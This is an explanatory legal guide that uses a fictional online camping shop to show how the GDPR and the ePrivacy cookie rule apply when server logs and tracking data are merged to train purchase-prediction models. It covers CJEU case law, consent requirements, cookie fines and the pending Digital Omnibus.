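# Data protection duties when server logs and user tracking data are merged to train predictive models under the GDPR

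## The pipeline and the rules that apply to it

Companies that sell online usually keep two records of each visit. One is the server log, where the web server records the IP address, time, page requested, browser's description of itself and status code for every request. The other is tracking data, such as clicks, scrolling, mouse movement and time on a page, which a script records in the visitor's browser or app, usually with a cookie or account number attached. Many companies match the two and train statistical models on the result to predict which visitors will buy, cancel a subscription or commit fraud.

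Two European Union laws govern this practice. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, covers almost any handling of information about people. The ePrivacy Directive, formally the *Directive on privacy and electronic communications* (2002), among other things limits what a company may store on a visitor's device or read from it. Neither law forbids predictive models, but they attach conditions to each step of building one. A company can meet the conditions for collecting data and still have no right to merge them.

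### The worked example: an online shop

The shop is fictional. It sells camping equipment, operates from an EU country, turns over about €15 million a year and has 200,000 visitors a month. Its three web servers share the incoming requests, so the records of one person's visit may be spread across three log files. Every few minutes each server sends its new lines to a central log store, which the shop's engineers search when a page fails or somebody tries to break into the system.

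The shop tracks visitors through an outside analytics vendor. Every page includes a short script from the vendor, which puts a cookie with a random visitor number on the device, records what the visitor does and sends the events to the vendor's servers. Once a night the vendor delivers a file of events to the shop's data warehouse, a database for analysis that also receives the log lines and the shop's order records.

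The shop joins the sources there into one table with a row per visitor. Each row records how many pages the person opened in the past 30 days, how long they spent on tent pages, how often the site returned an error, and whether they have bought before. The shop combines the sources because each has gaps. A visitor who blocks the vendor's script, or a page that fails to load, leaves log lines but no events. The logs contain nothing about scrolling or reading time.

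The shop trains the model on past data, where the outcome is already known. It picks a past date, say 1 September, fills each row with what the visitor had done up to that date, and adds a column for whether they bought anything in the following 30 days. The training software adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output fits that column as closely as it can. The shop then runs the model on current visitors. A score of 0.62 means an estimated 62 percent chance of a purchase within 30 days. The marketing team offers discount vouchers to visitors with middling scores, assuming that those with the highest scores would have paid full price anyway.

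By the time the model has been trained, data from a single visit has been copied to a web server, the log store, the vendor and the warehouse, and has had some influence on the model.

### Matching a log line to a tracking event

On the evening of 14 October 2026 a visitor opens the page for a tent. One of the three servers writes this line:

```
203.0.113.42 [14/Oct/2026:19:42:07 +0200] "GET /tents/ridge-2" 200 "Mozilla/5.0 (Windows NT 10.0; Win64; x64; rv:150.0) Gecko/20100101 Firefox/150.0" vid=7f3a91c2
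```

Half a minute later the vendor's script sends this event:

```
{"event": "scroll", "time": "2026-10-14T17:42:39Z", "visitor_id": "7f3a91c2", "account": "48213", "page": "/tents/ridge-2", "depth_pct": 80, "seconds_on_page": 32}
```

| Field | Log line | Tracking event | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP address | 203.0.113.42 | none | The network address from which the request came |
| Time | 19:42:07, two hours ahead of UTC | 17:42:39 UTC | When the server answered; when the script sent the event |
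| Page | /tents/ridge-2 | /tents/ridge-2 | The tent's product page ("GET" is the ordinary request to fetch a page) |
| Status code | 200 | none | The server found the page and sent it |
| Browser description | Firefox 150 on 64-bit Windows | none | Text that the browser sends with each request |
| Visitor number | 7f3a91c2 | 7f3a91c2 | The random value in the cookie |
| Account number | none | 48213 | Present because the visitor had logged in |
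| Event type | none | scroll | What the visitor did |
| Scroll depth | none | 80 | How far down the page the visitor got, in percent |
| Time on page | none | 32 | Seconds since the page opened |

The visitor number is the join key, the value that both records share. It appears in the log only because the shop arranged for that. The script sets the cookie under the shop's own web address, so the browser sends it back with every later request, and the shop configured its servers to write it at the end of each line. The warehouse converts both times to UTC, finds the rows that contain 7f3a91c2 and pairs them. The account number then links the pair to customer 48213, whose name, delivery address and past orders the shop already has.

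Some log lines have no visitor number to serve as a key, because a new visitor's first request arrives before the script has set a cookie. For these, the shop searches the logs for a line from the next few minutes that has a visitor number and the same IP address and browser description, then copies the number across. This looser match works well for a household with one laptop, but in an office where forty people share an IP address and a standard browser, it may well add one person's visit to another person's row.

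### The legal terms

Article 4 of the GDPR defines the regulation's terms. It appears in *CHAPTER I*, published by the CNPD, Luxembourg's data protection authority.

The GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural ...", whom it calls the data subject. Data can be personal even if the company does not have the person's name, because a person can be identified indirectly, for example through an identification number, location data or an online identifier.

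Processing covers nearly everything a company can do with such data. The definition's examples range from collection to erasure and include "alignment or combination". Joining two tables that the shop already holds is therefore processing in its own right, and so is training a model on the result. Profiling is a narrower term for automated processing that evaluates something about a person, such as their preferences, interests or likely behaviour. The shop's purchase scores fit that description.

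The controller is whoever determines the purposes and means of the processing, which here is the shop. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The analytics vendor is a processor as long as it collects and stores events only for the shop. If it also used the events to improve its own products, it would be choosing its own purpose and would be a controller for that use. These roles depend on what each company actually decides, so a contract that calls the vendor a processor does not by itself make it one.

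The GDPR covers a controller with an establishment in the EU, wherever its servers are. It also covers companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there, so a foreign competitor tracking the same shoppers would face the same rules.

Every processing of personal data needs a lawful basis, one of six grounds that Article 6 lists in the CNPD's *CHAPTER II*. They are:

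- the person's consent for one or more specific purposes
- necessity for a contract with the person
- a legal obligation on the controller
- the protection of somebody's vital interests
- a task in the public interest or under official authority
- legitimate interest, meaning that the controller or a third party has an interest that makes the processing necessary and that the person's own interests and rights do not override

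A controller needs a lawful basis and must also follow the principles in Article 5, which apply whichever basis it picks. *Principles of Data Protection*, guidance from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, describes compliance with these principles as a controller's first step.

| Principle in Article 5 | What the controller must do |
|---|---|
| Lawfulness, fairness and transparency | Have a lawful basis, treat people fairly and be open with them about the processing |
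| Purpose limitation | Collect data for specified, explicit purposes and not reuse them in ways incompatible with those purposes |
| Data minimisation | Process only the personal data that the purpose requires |
| Accuracy | Keep data correct, and erase or fix what is wrong without delay |
| Storage limitation | Keep data in identifiable form no longer than the purpose requires |
| Integrity and confidentiality | Protect data against unauthorised use, loss and damage |
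| Accountability | Take responsibility for all of the above and be able to demonstrate it |

Several of these principles are hard to reconcile with the shop's pipeline. The engineers wanted logs to repair pages and catch intruders, and predicting tent sales is a different purpose. A data scientist would like to keep every column in case it helps, but data minimisation requires the shop to justify each one. The loose match for lines without a visitor number is an accuracy problem as well as a technical one. Because the model learns from what people did in the 30 days after a given date, the warehouse has to keep identifiable history for at least that long, and the shop will have to justify keeping it longer.

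### How the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive divide the work

The ePrivacy Directive mostly addresses telephone and internet providers, but Article 5(3) applies to other companies too. It requires a company to inform users clearly and obtain their consent before storing information on their devices or reading information already there, whether or not that information is personal. The rule has two exceptions, one for transmitting a communication and one for what is strictly necessary to provide a service that the user has explicitly requested.

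The Belgian data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of EU data protection authorities that issues common guidance, how Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive fits with the GDPR. The EDPB's *Opinion 5/2019 on the interplay between the ePrivacy Directive and the GDPR* (2019) applies the principle that a specific law prevails over a general one, but only on the point that the specific law regulates. Article 5(3) therefore takes precedence over the six grounds in Article 6 of the GDPR when a company places or reads a cookie, so the company cannot rely on its legitimate interest to set a tracking cookie. The GDPR governs any later processing of the personal data, which needs a lawful basis under Article 6.

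The Board gives an example similar to the shop's case. A data broker builds profiles from browsing data gathered through cookies, and may add personal data from commercial partners. Placing and reading the cookies must comply with the national law implementing Article 5(3), and the later processing, including that of the cookie data, needs its own legal basis under the GDPR.

In the shop's case, the directive applies when the vendor's script writes 7f3a91c2 to the visitor's device and each time the script reads it back. The GDPR applies to the vendor's storage of the events, the nightly delivery, the join, the training and the scoring. It also applies to the server log if a log line relates to an identifiable visitor, because the line is then personal data. A visitor's click on "accept" may be enough to allow the cookie, but whether the shop may combine the events with its logs and order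 history depends on the purposes the visitor agreed to.

Data protection authorities enforce the GDPR, which applies directly in every member state. The directive works through national statutes, and the EDPB notes that a data protection authority can enforce Article 5(3) only if national law gives it that power. In some countries, the shop could therefore answer to one regulator for its cookie and to another for its joined table.

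### The maximum fines

Article 83 of the GDPR, in the CNPD's *CHAPTER VIII*, sets two maximum fines. The lower one is €10 million or 2 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It applies to violations of Articles 25 to 39, among others, which contain the duties on security, breach notification, risk assessment and contracts with processors. The upper one is €20 million or 4 percent of turnover, whichever is higher. It applies to violations of the Article 5 principles, the rules on lawful basis and consent, people's rights over their data and the rules on transfers outside the EU.

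Four percent of the shop's €15 million turnover is €600,000, so its maximum fine is the flat €20 million, which is more than it takes in a year. In both tiers, the percentage exceeds the flat sum only when turnover is above €500 million.

These figures are ceilings. Each fine must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and the authority must weigh, among other factors, the gravity and duration of the breach, the number of people affected, whether the company acted deliberately and how far it cooperated. If linked operations break several provisions, the total fine cannot exceed the ceiling for the most serious breach. This limit matters for a data pipeline because one unlawful merger can breach three or four articles at once. Authorities can also order a company to limit or stop its processing, and a company that ignores such an order can be fined up to the higher ceiling. People who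 suffer damage from a breach can claim compensation under Article 82, including for non-financial damage.

None of these amounts applies automatically to a breach of the cookie rule. The directive leaves it to the member states to set penalties, which may include criminal ones.

### Where the Digital Omnibus stands

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing parts of both laws in a package known as the Digital Omnibus. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the package split into two bills and what happened to each. The bill on artificial intelligence, which mainly postpones duties under the EU's AI Act, became law in July 2026. The bill on data, privacy and cybersecurity, which has not become law, would amend the definition of personal data, the cookie rule, the use of legitimate interest for AI and the duty to report breaches, among other things. The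 Commission estimated that the changes would save businesses up to €5 billion by 2029; critics regard the package as deregulation.

The Council of the EU, which represents the 27 national governments, agreed its position on the data bill on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia opposed the text, and the European Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February (Rudl, *EU-Länder einig beim Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). Negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission can begin only after that (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

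Those talks could still change much of the bill. The privacy campaign group noyb went through more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and ePrivacy alone for its *Ranking* of members of the European Parliament. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Daten-Omnibus* that any line of the text may change before there is a deal. Even after a deal, the Council's version would give member states 24 months to write the new cookie rule into national law. Muna Turki still treated the bill as a proposal in an article of 17 November 2026 on netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* page.

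A shop that builds a joined table today must therefore still comply fully with the GDPR and its country's existing ePrivacy statute, whatever the Omnibus may later allow.

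## Working out which records are personal data

The GDPR applies to the shop's pipeline only where the records are personal data, so the shop has to classify each source first. It has to classify the records again after the join, because a combined row can identify someone whom neither source identified alone. Whether a record is personal data also depends on who holds it.

### Two questions for every record

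The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft the Board released for public consultation in July, reduce the test to two questions: whether the information relates to a person and, if so, whether the holder has identified that person or could do so. If either answer is no, the information is anonymous for that holder.

Information can relate to a person through its content, its purpose or its effect, and one of these is enough. A log line for the tent page relates to the visitor by content, because it records what the visitor did. The draft illustrates effect with a firm that collects its taxis' locations to plan routes. The same data show when a driver takes a break. A log line recording that a server ran out of memory concerns a machine, but if the shop counts the errors each visitor encountered so that it can predict who will leave, the count relates to the visitor by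 purpose.

Some lines in the shop's logs don't relate to any person. A monitoring program requests the front page once a minute to check that the site is up, which adds 1,440 lines a day. These lines are not personal data, but they are in the same files as the visitors' lines, and the EDPB treats all of a mixed dataset as personal data unless the holder handles the parts separately.

The draft defines identifying a person as distinguishing them from others in a given context, which makes it possible to treat them differently. This can be done without a name. If only one person in a street is wearing a black suit and walking a dog, those two facts identify them there. The holder must consider every means of identification "reasonably likely to be used", taking account of the cost and time, the available technology and any extra information within reach. For the data to count as anonymous,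 the chance of identification must be insignificant, though it need not be zero.

According to the draft, lacking the skill to identify people does not by itself make a company's records anonymous, because the company may be able to hire somebody who has that skill. A lack of motive also counts for little, since motives are hard to prove and can change. A contract that forbids identification helps only as a supplement to technical measures, because the parties can rewrite or ignore it.

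For each record, the shop can therefore work through these steps:

1. Note who holds the record, and whether that company uses it for its own purposes or on somebody else's behalf.
2. Check whether the record relates to a person by content, purpose or effect.
3. Look for anything that already singles the person out, such as an account number.
4. If there is nothing, list what the holder could add from its own tables or obtain from others, and what any company receiving the record could add.
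5. Start again with the joined row.

### IP addresses and consent strings

The leading case on website logs is *Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (C-582/14), decided in 2016 by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts. Breyer had visited websites of the German federal government and sued to stop it from keeping his IP address after his visits. Most of the sites kept log files to prevent attacks and help prosecute attackers. The files held much the same fields as the shop's, plus search terms and the amount of data transferred.

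Breyer had a dynamic IP address, which his internet provider changed for each connection. The government could not identify him from the address, but the provider could. A German appeal court had held that the address and date were personal data only if the visitor revealed his identity during the visit, for instance by typing an email address that contained his name.

The CJEU went further, reasoning that a record need not identify anybody by itself, since a person can be identifiable "indirectly". One party need not hold all the information needed to identify the person, but combining it must be a means reasonably likely to be used. It is not if the law forbids it, or if it takes so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant. German law did not let the internet provider give Breyer's details directly to a website operator. After a cyberattack, however,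 the operator could apparently go to the authorities, who could obtain the details from the provider and bring a prosecution. The Court held that a dynamic IP address is personal data for a website operator that has legal means of this kind.

That answer depends on the legal route existing, which the Court left to the German judges to confirm. The shop should check whether its own country's law provides such a route. Its engineers search the logs for intruders and would presumably report a serious attack to the police, so the shop would struggle to argue that it has none. Breyer's case arose under the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced, but the CJEU has since called the two laws' definitions of personal data essentially identical.

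Eight years later, in *IAB Europe v Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit* (2024), case C-604/22, the EU Court of Justice applied similar reasoning to data that looks even less personal. IAB Europe, a trade association for online advertising, runs a standard that records a visitor's cookie banner choices as a string of characters, which websites, data brokers and advertising platforms can read. The Court held that the string is personal data if reasonable means can link it to an identifier, such as the IP address of the user's device, and so identify the user. This applied to IAB Europe too, although it could not see its members' data or make the link without outside help.

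IAB Europe reads the judgment narrowly, arguing that the Court does not seem to regard the consent string in isolation as personal data. That is a fair reading of the wording, but it does not help the shop much. A web server receives an IP address with every request, and if the shop stores the string next to the visitor number, the string is no longer in isolation. Similarly, a scroll depth of 80 percent does not identify anyone on its own, but in the joined table it describes customer 48213.

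### Pseudonymised data in different hands

In pseudonymised data, codes replace names and other direct identifiers, and somebody keeps the key. Whether such data are personal data for a recipient without the key was long disputed, until a case involving the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, largely resolved the question. The SRB dealt with the collapse of Spain's Banco Popular in 2017 and later asked the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. In total, 2,855 people submitted 23,822 comments, and the system gave each comment a random 33-digit code. The SRB sent 1,104 of the comments, with their codes, to the consultancy Deloitte, but only the SRB could match the codes to names.

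Some commenters complained that the SRB's privacy statement had not mentioned Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for EU institutions, agreed. The SRB replied that the comments were not personal data for Deloitte, so Deloitte did not count as a recipient.

In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), case C-413/23 P, the EU Court of Justice rejected the EDPS's argument that pseudonymised data are personal for everyone simply because a key exists. The comments that the SRB had shared with Deloitte were still personal data for the SRB, which had the key. They might not be personal data for Deloitte, but only if Deloitte could neither undo the SRB's safeguards nor identify the commenters in some other way, such as by cross-checking the comments against other data. The Court did not decide whether Deloitte met these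 conditions.

Pseudonymised data can also become personal again when a recipient passes them on. If nobody can rule out that the next company has reasonable means of identifying people, the data are personal for that transfer and for the next company's use of them. Pier Giorgio Chiara (2025) points out in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection* that the Court set no clear standard for which safeguards are good enough. Companies therefore have to argue case by case that their safeguards are sufficient.

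The SRB lost on the privacy statement. A controller must name the recipients, or categories of recipients, when it collects the data, partly so that people can decide whether to provide it. The Court therefore assessed this duty from the controller's perspective at the time of collection. The SRB knew who the authors were, so it had to mention Deloitte even if Deloitte could not identify any of them. The shop's privacy notice must likewise mention its vendor and any company to which it plans to send pseudonymised visitor data.

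The judges found no need to examine the EDPS's argument that Deloitte was working under a contract with the SRB, so they left the position of processors open. The EDPB's *Report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation of 12 December 2025* describes a consultation where some participants wanted to look only at what the processor itself could do, in which case well-pseudonymised data could be anonymous in its hands. Others replied that a processor acts for the controller and must share its perspective.

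The EDPB's draft takes the latter view, on the grounds that EU law has a separate category of processors to keep controllers from escaping their obligations by outsourcing the work. In its example, an online retailer sends excerpts from its customer records to an agency for analysis. The retailer can identify the customers, so the excerpts are personal data for the agency too. Without this rule, an agency that received only codes could say that the GDPR's security and breach-reporting duties did not apply to it.

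### Why "we hold no names" is not enough

In the draft's most useful example for web tracking, several websites share an advertising provider. They send the provider a pseudonym for each user and the pages that user visited, but no names, IP addresses or email addresses. The pseudonym is computed from a fingerprint of the user's device, which is a combination of features such as browser, operating system, screen resolution and time zone that sets the device apart from others. The provider uses the pseudonym to link visits across the websites, profile each user and choose advertisements.

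The EDPB considers both the fingerprint and the pseudonym personal data for the websites and for the provider. The provider has no direct contact with the users and may never learn who they are, but it tells them apart and shows them different advertisements, which meets the EDPB's definition of identification.

The industry does not fully accept this. At the December event, some participants asked the Board to reconsider whether singling out one user should count as identification, while others insisted that an identifier used to target somebody is plainly personal data. The SRB judgment supports the sceptics less than it may seem to, because each of the SRB's codes labelled one comment and so did not show Deloitte which comments came from the same person. The shop's visitor number, by contrast, links every visit from the same browser, which is why the shop uses it.

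### The shop, the vendor and an outside buyer

Suppose the shop also wants to sell the joined table to a market research firm, after removing the IP addresses and replacing account and visitor numbers with new codes. The table below applies the test to each kind of record.

| Record | The shop | The analytics vendor | The research firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line from the monitoring program | Not personal if handled separately | Does not receive it | Does not receive it |
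| Log line without a visitor number | Personal, because of the IP address and a legal route to the subscriber | Does not receive it | Does not receive it |
| Tracking event | Personal, because the visitor or account number singles out the visitor | Personal | Does not receive it |
| Joined row | Personal, because it leads to a name and address | Does not receive it | Does not receive it |
| Joined row with new codes | Personal, because the shop can still match the row to a customer | Does not receive it | Depends on what else the firm can obtain and who else will get the data |

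While the vendor acts as a processor, it judges whether the events are personal data from the shop's perspective. For any use that makes it a controller, it judges this from its own perspective. The events are still personal data in that case, because the vendor recognises returning visitors by number and some events also carry an account number.

It is less clear whether the rows would be personal data for the research firm. Each row would show which products somebody looked at, on which days, and what they bought. If the firm also has card-payment records, a €349 purchase at 20:04 on 14 October may match exactly one cardholder, and the row would then be personal data for the firm. The EDPB expects identification to succeed more often with detailed records of individuals than with aggregate figures, and a row this detailed would not easily meet its three criteria for anonymity. Figures for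 weekly tent sales by region would be far safer to sell.

Even if the firm could not identify anyone, the shop would still be disclosing personal data through the sale. It would need a lawful basis for the disclosure and would have to cover the firm in its privacy notice.

### How one login names earlier visits

The visitor who looked at the tent on 14 October had been to the site before without logging in. Three of the earlier log lines, with the browser description shortened, are:

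```
198.51.100.23 [02/Oct/2026:12:31:04 +0200] "GET /" 200 "...Firefox/150.0"
198.51.100.23 [02/Oct/2026:12:31:40 +0200] "GET /tents" 200 "...Firefox/150.0" vid=7f3a91c2
203.0.113.42 [09/Oct/2026:21:15:18 +0200] "GET /tents/ridge-2" 200 "...Firefox/150.0" vid=7f3a91c2
```

None of the three lines contains a name or an account number. On 14 October the visitor logs in, and the tracking event records both visitor number 7f3a91c2 and account 48213. The shop can now search its warehouse for older lines with that visitor number, which links two of the three to the account. The third has no visitor number, but the shop's looser match links it too because it came 36 seconds before one of the others.

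A single login has linked a name and a delivery address to visits made up to twelve days earlier. The lunchtime visit came from a different network, and if that network belongs to an employer, the shop also has a clue to where the customer works.

The German appeal court in Breyer's case considered only the visit during which a user revealed their identity. A lasting cookie links that identity to every visit with the same browser. The shop cannot call the older lines anonymous until the login happens, because the test covers identifiable people as well as identified ones, and the shop built its warehouse to make this match. Lines from visitors who never log in are also personal data, because of the IP address and because the visitor number distinguishes each browser. If two people share a laptop, the match may attach one person's visits to the other's account, but the lines are still personal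 data.

### When browsing reveals something sensitive

Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to special-category data, which include information revealing a person's ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, health, sex life or sexual orientation. A company may not process them unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The shop has never asked customers for this information, but the CJEU has held that data from which somebody can infer it may also count as special-category data.

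*OT* (C-184/20, 2022) concerned a Lithuanian law that made people declare private interests for publication online. The Court held that publishing the name of somebody's spouse or partner can indirectly disclose their sexual orientation, and that this is processing of special-category data. The Court applied the same idea to web tracking in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, 2023). Meta was collecting data on its users' visits to other websites and apps and linking it to their accounts. The Court held that collecting and linking visits to websites or apps that relate to a sensitive subject is special-category processing if it allows sensitive information to be revealed, even if the information is wrong or the company was not looking for it.

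*Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024) is the case closest to ordinary retail. A German pharmacist sold pharmacy-only, non-prescription medicines through Amazon. The Court treated the order details, including the customer's name, delivery address and choice of medicine, as health data. A probable link to the buyer's health was enough, even though the customer might have been buying for someone else.

The obvious objection to this reading is that it could cover almost everything. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advised the Court in *Lindenapotheke*, thought the connection between such an order and the buyer's own health too uncertain, but the judges did not follow him. If a probable inference is enough, a camping shop's logs could also contain special-category data. The server logs the address of each page a visitor opens, and some of those pages might sell halal meals, gluten-free meals, or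 tents with step-free entrances for wheelchair users.

The rule may have limits, because the medicine orders and the sensitive websites in the Meta case pointed to something sensitive far more directly than one view of a halal curry does. But none of the three judgments specifies how probable an inference must be, so a cautious shop cannot dismiss the risk. Joining the records increases that risk, because eleven halal orders in a year support a fairly strong inference and a single page view does not. The vendor could face a greater risk, since it would be close to Meta's position if it also worked for an online pharmacy and linked visits across its clients.

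One sensitive column can make a whole table special-category data. The EDPB's draft cites the *Meta* judgment for this rule, which applies to a mixed dataset when nobody can process its parts separately. The simplest precaution for the shop is to record such visits as "food" or "tents" before the join and leave out the exact page.

### The dispute over the definition

The Commission had already opposed the data protection authorities in the SRB case, supporting the SRB while the EDPB supported the EDPS. The EDPB warned the Court that the SRB's view would let companies share, publish and export pseudonymised data without any GDPR restriction.

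Two months after the judgment, the Commission proposed in the Digital Omnibus to add its own version to the GDPR's definition of personal data. Information would not be personal data for a company that could not itself identify the person by means reasonably likely to be used, and would not become so merely because a later recipient could. Chiara describes the proposal as an attempt to codify recent case law, above all the SRB judgment, but the rule about later recipients is hard to reconcile with that judgment. According to the Court, when a company makes data available to somebody who can identify the people in them, the data are personal for the recipient and, indirectly, for the company.

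White reports that the Council's position of October 2026 keeps the definition of personal data unchanged and adds a provision on pseudonymisation. Cornelißen identifies this provision as a new Article 25a and thinks it brings back part of the Commission's idea. Pseudonymised data would not be personal for a third party that cannot identify the people behind them. If that party passed the data to somebody who can, it would again be processing personal data. Processors would always remain under the GDPR, and the EDPB would have to explain what pseudonymisation and anonymisation require in practice.

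If Article 25a became law in this form, the research firm could rely on a statute instead of a judgment, though it would still have to show that it could not identify anyone. The change would not help the vendor, which is a processor, and the shop's own tables would still be personal data.

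## Getting permission to collect tracking data

Under Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, the cookie rule, a company usually needs consent for a cookie or script unless it is strictly necessary for a service the visitor asked for. Data protection authorities judge necessity from the visitor's point of view. An online shop can set a cookie that stores the contents of a shopper's basket without consent, because the basket wouldn't work otherwise. It needs consent for an analytics cookie, because its pages work just as well for the visitor without one.

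### Why the script needs consent and the log mostly does not

The EDPB (2024) explained which technical operations the rule covers in its Guidelines 2/2023 (current version 2.0, 7 October 2024). In the Board's view, a company gains access to information when it takes active steps to get it, typically by instructing the device to send something back. Setting a cookie does this, because the browser returns the cookie with every later request, and so does JavaScript code that measures scrolling and reports the result. Storage counts however brief or small it is.

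The vendor's script therefore needs consent for measuring scroll depth as well as for its cookie.

Ordinary server logs are different because the browser sends its IP address, the address of the requested page and a description of itself to get the page, without any instruction from the shop. Even if receiving these details counted as access, a server can hardly answer a request without them, so the exception for transmitting a communication or the one for a requested service would normally apply. A website that keeps only ordinary logs therefore usually needs no cookie banner.

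The shop's logs are not quite ordinary, however, because the visitor number in them comes from the cookie and needs the same consent.

The EDPB says the fixed IP address of a home router can count as information from the user's device. A company that tracks people by IP address alone must therefore follow the consent rule unless it can be sure the address comes from elsewhere, such as equipment an internet provider shares among many customers. An engineer who looks up why a page failed is not tracking anybody, but the shop's looser match, which pairs lines by IP address and browser description, is much closer to the tracking the EDPB meant.

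Some lawyers think the Board reads the cookie rule too broadly. Mondaq's *EDPB reiterates its broad reading of the cookie rule* (2023) describes the Board's interpretation of "storage", "information" and "access" as very wide and says it may have unintended consequences. The guidelines do not bind the courts, which could read the rule more narrowly. But the Board's members include many of the authorities that impose cookie fines, so a shop that relies on a narrower reading should expect to defend it in court.

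### Fingerprints, session recordings and tracking through the shop's own server

Device fingerprinting works without cookies, but it still needs consent because the script reads the device's features from the browser, and reading is enough to trigger the rule. The EDPB's predecessor reached this conclusion in 2014 and did not exempt sites that use fingerprints only for their own visitor statistics. It is less clear whether a fingerprint built only from data the browser sends automatically needs consent, for the same reasons as with the IP address.

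The EDPB still regards it as access when the calculation is done on the device and only the result is sent. For example, if a company's script turns a customer's email address into a code inside the browser, sending the code counts as access because the script instructs the browser to send it.

Session replay goes further than the shop's current tracking. A script records mouse movements, clicks, typing and the page as the visitor saw it, so that staff can watch the visit later. In 2017 Steven Englehardt, Gunes Acar and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University found session replay companies' scripts on 482 of the 50,000 most visited websites. Some of the scripts collected text that people had typed into forms but never submitted. Replay can help a designer find a confusing checkout page, but it fails the necessity test because a shopper can buy a tent without it. A company therefore needs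 consent to use it. The company should also block form fields from the recording, since consent doesn't permit collecting more data than the purpose requires.

Many companies have moved tracking from the browser to their own servers, partly because browsers and ad blockers stop scripts from outside vendors. Whether they need consent under Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive depends on where the information comes from. In the common arrangement, a script still collects the scrolls and clicks but sends them to the shop's own web address, and the shop's server forwards them to the vendor. The shop is still reading the visitor's device, so it still needs consent. If instead the shop's order system reports that order 5512 has been paid, the information originates on the server and Article 5(3) does not apply, though the GDPR does. If that report includes the visitor number from the cookie,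 Article 5(3) would apply again.

### What valid consent requires

The ePrivacy Directive uses the GDPR's definition of consent. The leading case is *Planet49* (C-673/17), which the CJEU decided in October 2019. Planet49 ran an online lottery in Germany. Its entry form had a pre-ticked checkbox that let an analytics service set cookies and track the entrant's browsing for advertising.

The Court held that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent, because nobody can tell whether a user who left it ticked had agreed or had not read it. Clicking the button to enter the lottery did not count as consent either. This applied whether or not the cookies held personal data. Planet49 also had to tell users how long the cookies would last and whether third parties could access them. The Court did not decide whether a company may require people to agree to advertising before they can enter a lottery, since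 the German court had not asked.

Together with Articles 4 and 7 of the GDPR, the judgment gives the shop this checklist:

- The visitor takes a clear action, such as clicking a button. Scrolling on or closing the banner is not enough.
- The script does not run until the visitor has taken that action.
- The visitor can refuse without losing the service.
- The banner names each purpose and lets the visitor choose between them.
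- It says who will receive the data and how long each cookie lasts.
- Withdrawing consent is as easy as giving it.
- The shop can prove that the person consented.

The condition on purposes matters most for a pipeline that merges data. Visitors who read "we use cookies to improve our site" on a banner might expect the shop to count page views, not to link their scrolling to their order history and estimate whether they are about to buy. The GDPR determines whether the shop needs consent for that later use, but the shop can rely on the banner only if its text describes that use.

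### Who answers for the vendor's script

Fashion ID, a German online clothing retailer, put Facebook's "Like" button on its site. Every visitor's browser then sent the visitor's IP address and browser description to Facebook, even if the visitor had no Facebook account and didn't click the button. In *Fashion ID* (C-40/17, 2019), the CJEU held that the retailer was a joint controller with Facebook for collecting and transmitting the data, because it had chosen to embed the button and benefited from the publicity. The retailer was not responsible for what Facebook did with the data afterwards.

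The Court also held that the website operator must obtain any consent needed, because the visit to its website triggers the collection. The operator must do so before the transmission starts, and only for the steps for which it is jointly responsible.

The camping shop is therefore responsible for a faulty consent banner even if the vendor designed it. If the vendor also uses the tracking events to improve its own products, the shop and the vendor are likely to be joint controllers for the collection, and the banner must name the vendor and state that use.

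### Fines

The CNIL, the French data protection authority, has imposed the best-known cookie fines. It can act against companies with EU headquarters in Ireland because the GDPR's single lead authority system does not cover the ePrivacy Directive, as France's highest administrative court confirmed in 2022.

| Company | Announced | Fine | What the CNIL objected to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | January 2022 | €150 million | Refusing cookies took more clicks than accepting them |
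| Facebook | January 2022 | €60 million | The same |
| Google | September 2025 | €325 million | Cookies set without valid consent when people created an account, and advertisements placed among Gmail messages |
| Shein | September 2025 | €150 million | Cookies set before any choice, incomplete information and refusals that did not work |
| Condé Nast (the *Vanity Fair* site in France) | November 2025 | €750,000 | Cookies set before any choice and refusals that did not work |
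| American Express | November 2025 | €1.5 million | Cookies set without consent or after a refusal, and still read after people had withdrawn consent |

Part of Google's 2025 fine was for the Gmail advertisements, so the total overstates what a cookie violation costs. Shein's fine is more instructive for a retailer. About 12 million people in France visited its site each month. When a visitor clicked "refuse all", the site set new cookies anyway and went on reading the old ones. Shein said it would appeal. The CNIL also imposes much smaller fines. It fined Condé Nast €750,000 for similar faults on one magazine's site, which would still be 5 percent of the camping shop's annual turnover.

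### Exceptions for counting visitors

Authorities and legislators have repeatedly tried to let websites count visitors without asking permission. In France, the CNIL already allows a site to measure its audience without consent if it does so only on its own behalf, produces only anonymous statistics and does not follow people across other sites or apps. The CNIL also forbids the site to cross-reference the data with other processing or pass them to third parties. It recommends that the cookie last no more than 13 months and that the site delete the information after 25 months.

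The United Kingdom added exceptions to its own version of the cookie rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A site may collect usage statistics to improve its service if it tells users clearly and gives them a simple, free way to object. It may share the information only with anyone helping to make the improvements. Other exceptions cover adapting a site's appearance to the user's preferences and locating a person who has asked for emergency help. The Act also raised the maximum fine for breaking the cookie rule from £500,000 to £17.5 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover.

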